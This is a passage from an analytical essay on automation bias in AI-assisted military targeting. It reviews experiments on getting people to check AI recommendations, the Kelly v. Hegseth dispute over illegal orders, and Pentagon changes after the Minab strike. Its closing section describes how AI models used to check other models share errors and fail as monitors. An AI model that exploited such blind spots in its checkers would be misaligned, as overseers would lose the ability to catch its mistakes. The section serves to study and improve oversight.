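On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video urging service members and intelligence staff to disobey illegal orders. President Trump accused them of sedition. Maurer writes that ten days later, CNN and The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered forces to kill everyone on a boat suspected of carrying drugs. A second strike killed two survivors of the first. Hegseth called the reporting fabricated. Maurer argues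 that if Hegseth gave such an order, it denied quarter to shipwrecked men, and the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it.

Killing the survivors is close to the lifeboat case. The wider campaign is harder for a subordinate to judge. Maurer counts at least 35 boat strikes in 2025 and says that most expert commentators considered them illegal. But a drone operator would have received the order through the normal chain of command, for what looked like a military mission. The operator would have found nothing in the *Manual for Courts-Martial* to show that the order was patently unlawful. The dispute over the strikes is mainly about law, such as whether the president had authority to order them, unlike the farm case, where the law is clear and the error is factual.

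Hegseth then censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who had appeared in the video, and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension (*Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, The First Amendment Encyclopedia, 2026). Kelly sued. In February 2026, a grand jury refused to indict him, and a judge blocked the Pentagon from punishing him, writing that it had "trampled on" his freedom of speech (*Judge says Pentagon ‘trampled on’ Sen. Kelly’s First Amendment rights*, The Pulse of NH, 2026).

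The government appealed. According to Reason (2026), it relied mainly on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the punishment of an active-duty officer who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders. It also argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed he had really been encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. At the May hearing, the judges seemed to lean towards Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The case concerns what a retired officer may say in public, so a ruling for either side would not establish which orders a serving pilot should refuse.

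The dispute could still affect those two minutes, because an officer who has seen a senator threatened with losing rank for talking about illegal orders may hesitate to ask how old the evidence is. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. Under Army doctrine, soldiers with complex doubts should seek legal advice, but in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying they could be "roadblocks". Nobody has measured whether staff have asked fewer questions since.

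Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order, punish those who knowingly or recklessly issue one, and make it an offence to obey one. The definition would cover orders that direct a crime, break a treaty or exceed the issuer's authority. These changes would help with orders like the one Hegseth allegedly gave. They would help less in the farm case, where the commander honestly believed the attack he ordered was lawful. The proposed offence of recklessly issuing an unlawful order could reach a commander who knew that his staff were approving targets without looking at the evidence, if a court found that the resulting order broke the duty to verify.

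Shulkitas proposes a written procedure for officers who have constitutional concerns about a lawful order. The officer sends the concern to the commander and copies an inspector general, but the commander still decides whether to go ahead. A pilot two minutes from release has no time for this, but an analyst who keeps finding old intercepts behind new nominations could use something similar. She may see only part of a pattern that an inspector with files from several units could recognise.

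## Ways to make people check, and how well they work

A headquarters can try to make its staff check AI recommendations by changing the software, the training or the way people review each other's work. Most experiments on such remedies come from medicine and other civilian fields. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, but only five studies concerned national security. They concluded that the most promising approach was to get users to examine the evidence for themselves. However, the most common measure of automation bias in these studies was how often people agreed with wrong advice. A remedy can do well on that measure simply by making people reject more advice, right or wrong.

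### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The software may ask for the user's own answer first, make the user wait for the advice, or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested these designs online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three times out of four. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to replace. Its last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

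| | No AI | AI with an explanation or confidence figure | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall score hardly changed, which suggests that doing worse with good advice cancelled most of the gain. The five-point loss on good advice may be due to chance, and Romeo and Conti describe the two groups as performing similarly when the AI was right.

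If the loss is real, whether forcing helps depends on how accurate the system is. At these rates, forcing adds 19 right answers for every 100 wrong recommendations and removes 5 for every 100 correct ones. With a system that is right 90% of the time, it would add 1.9 right answers in every 100 decisions and remove 4.5. A headquarters might still accept that for target nominations if it considers bombing a wake more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing a command post. A missile crew with one minute to decide would probably do worse, and may not have time to form its own answer.

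Other experiments also suggest that it matters whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's advice, and that each order has drawbacks. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* asked 150 people in Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty. According to Romeo and Conti, those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The review also describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice then influenced them more. Some doctors who answered first stuck to their original diagnosis. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who judged first were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. Those who rightly changed their answer were no more confident than people who had made a mistake.

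*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users may also resist the most effective designs because they find them frustrating.

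Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably help people notice that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI that became less reliable over time. Half gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Only three physicians in each half reported noticing the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 of the 48 said it had become less reliable.

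For the analyst in the farm case, forming her own view might take five minutes per entry instead of ninety seconds. Sixty entries would then take five hours instead of an hour and a half. She could still finish them in an eight-hour shift, but not if a new system doubled her list.

### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more if they expect to justify their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

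In a flight simulation, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same link among students and commercial pilots. The link may not be causal, because a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check carefully.

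The task closest to a military one involved 52 students identifying friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. But in a study of personnel selection that Romeo and Conti review, stressing people's responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly, while warning them about possible AI errors did.

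Holding people accountable takes little time beyond the checks themselves. A headquarters that can't learn the result of a strike can judge the analyst by her log instead, but it has to avoid rewarding the wrong thing. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite an anonymous Israeli source who said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. They also point out that staff may take the blame if they override the software and are wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow it. If commanders instead punish only wrong strikes, staff can protect themselves by rejecting sound nominations.

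### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, although they are meant to help users see when advice is wrong. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that highlighted what the AI considered suspicious. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

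Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that explanations made people trust correct and incorrect suggestions alike, but that seeing sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. In the farm case, a paragraph explaining why the site resembles a command post would probably help less than a line reading "radio fix: 11 hours old", with a link to the record. The analyst could read that line in a few seconds.

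Confidence figures have the same weakness as explanations. In the meal experiment, people who saw how uncertain the AI was did no better than people who saw an explanation, and both groups followed most of its wrong advice. Romeo and Conti report that Tatasciore and Loft, in a 2025 study, gave users feedback on how well their trust matched the system's accuracy, and that it didn't help.

### Training with errors

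In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared three kinds of training in an experiment with 144 students. The task was much like the 1999 flight simulation, and the computer gave six wrong directions. Students taught that they could verify the directions followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those taught that they must verify followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. A third group, also taught about automation bias and the errors it causes, followed 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction had no effect.

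This experiment is better evidence that training can help than the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, because it varied the training itself. But even the best-trained group followed over 40% of the wrong directions, and no kind of training reduced omission errors. Such training might therefore have done little to help staff who were reassured by the absence of a warning about Minab.

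Practice with planted errors may work better than a warning. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more than those who had only been told it could fail, though still not completely. Too many early errors can make people trust a system too little. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

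Military training should include both correct and wrong recommendations, and score trainees on both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends examinations for people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations, and regular certification of their units. These examinations could use planted errors. A headquarters could also plant errors in an analyst's daily queue of recommendations, if software removes them before they reach a pilot. If three of her sixty entries were planted, she would spend about 5% of her time on them, and her commander would learn how many of them she catches.

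### A second person

Skitka's experiment also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. In a related NASA study, professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias, though no pilots flew alone for comparison.

The experiment suggests that simply assigning another person to the same display is a poor use of staff, but independent review might still help. Both students in a pair watched the same screen at the same time. Only one could press the buttons, and the other had 75 multiplication problems to work on. That setup resembles a busy watch team more than a second analyst who receives the evidence separately and writes down an answer.

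### Changing the chain of command

Remedies for individuals can't restore information the chain of command has already lost. A headquarters could mark AI-written statements, report uncertainty to superiors, separate its reviewers, give one person the power to halt a strike, or limit each reviewer's workload. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these measures in a military hierarchy, so the case for them rests on theory and civilian experiments.

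Software could mark its own statements with almost no delay. The commander in the farm case would then have seen that three approvals depended on one program's label. Marking could also lead people to wrongly reject recommendations. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments approved fewer strikes when the information came from AI, which would be a mistake wherever the AI is as reliable as the human source.

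To pass uncertainty upward, the analyst could fill in fields for the age of the newest evidence, the number of separate sources, and her own confidence. This might take a minute per target. The fields would have to stay with the nomination until it reaches the pilot. The analyst may copy the software's 87 per cent if she sees it before entering her own confidence, so the form should show the software's figure only after she enters hers.

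Separating reviewers means hiding earlier approvals until each person has recorded a judgment. In the three-reviewer calculation, a chain whose later members trusted the first let through more than three times as many errors as one whose members judged independently. Separate reviews can run in parallel, so three ten-minute reviews can take ten minutes instead of half an hour, for the same staff time. A disagreement should lead to a closer look, because automatic rejection would lose many sound nominations. Separate reviewers would still have missed the age of the radio fix if nobody's file had included it.

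A person with the power to halt can act on a doubt that others would leave to someone else. Heng recommends similar roles for challenging assumptions when governments use AI advice to decide whether to go to war. About half of the halts would be mistaken at the invented rates used in the example of the pilot who sees a coffin. As with refusals, mistaken halts would do the most harm in missile defence. Everyone else may also check less because someone has this role.

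Limiting workloads is the most direct and most expensive remedy for an overloaded analyst. If she needs twenty minutes per entry, she can review 24 in an eight-hour shift, so a list of sixty requires two and a half analysts. A headquarters that can't find them has to shorten the list. Romeo and Conti review an experiment that indirectly supports giving people more time. In it, people with less time to make a final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer.

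Amoroso and colleagues propose software that slows people down before high-stakes decisions. They also warn that checking can use up the time AI was meant to save. In nuclear early warning, leaders have less than thirty minutes between launch and impact. If AI detects a launch three minutes sooner but verifying the detection takes five minutes longer, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

### What governments and armed forces have done

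US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one accountable person for each engagement that relies on AI targeting, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage.

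An accountable person who lacks the authority and time to stop a strike could end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they could not control. Reviewing every target at every stage would also take many people. US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, and four half-hour reviews of each would have taken 4,000 hours, or about 42 people working around the clock. An army could manage that, especially if it did some of the work before the war.

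The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify the training. A state could satisfy it with a lecture telling staff to verify everything, which is close to the instruction that had no significant effect in Skitka's experiment. A United Nations expert group has also addressed automation bias in its draft text on lethal autonomous weapons, but the group's mandate excludes most software that only recommends targets.

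According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the civilian-harm staff the Pentagon cut before Minab had worked under a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no US rule requires a pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

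After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets. It also worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources. These changes address known causes of the Minab strike, but no public figures show how many outdated records the new checks catch.

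The checks will also take up staff time. Suppose 40 of 2,000 targets have outdated records, and the software flags 70% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Staff would receive 126 flags, and 28 of them would be correct. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 21 hours. The software would miss the other 12 outdated records, and staff might trust those more than before because the software had checked them.

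### When a second AI shares the first one's errors

Using AI to check targets that AI recommended works only as far as the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

- FA is the share of false claims that both models accept.
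- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts.
- ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent.

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 4.2%. The second model still helps, but a planner who assumed independence would underestimate the errors that get through by more than a factor of four.

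Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a more independent checker could be worse overall if it made more errors.

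Adding more models has limited value because models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models together provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Using better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

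Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the radio fix is less than an hour old" and "the radio fix is at least an hour old". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

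These experiments used short claims, not intelligence files. In targeting, two very different models can make the same mistake because they read the same wrong record. If both had relied on the database entry for Minab, both could have labeled the school a naval facility. A checker that uses recent satellite images or the school's website could catch the error, even if it runs on the same model. Central Command could measure how often this works by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many the checker flags.

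After an entry is flagged, a person also has to update it, because Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. Otherwise the wrong record may return in the next target list, as it could at Minab after an analyst noticed the change in 2019.
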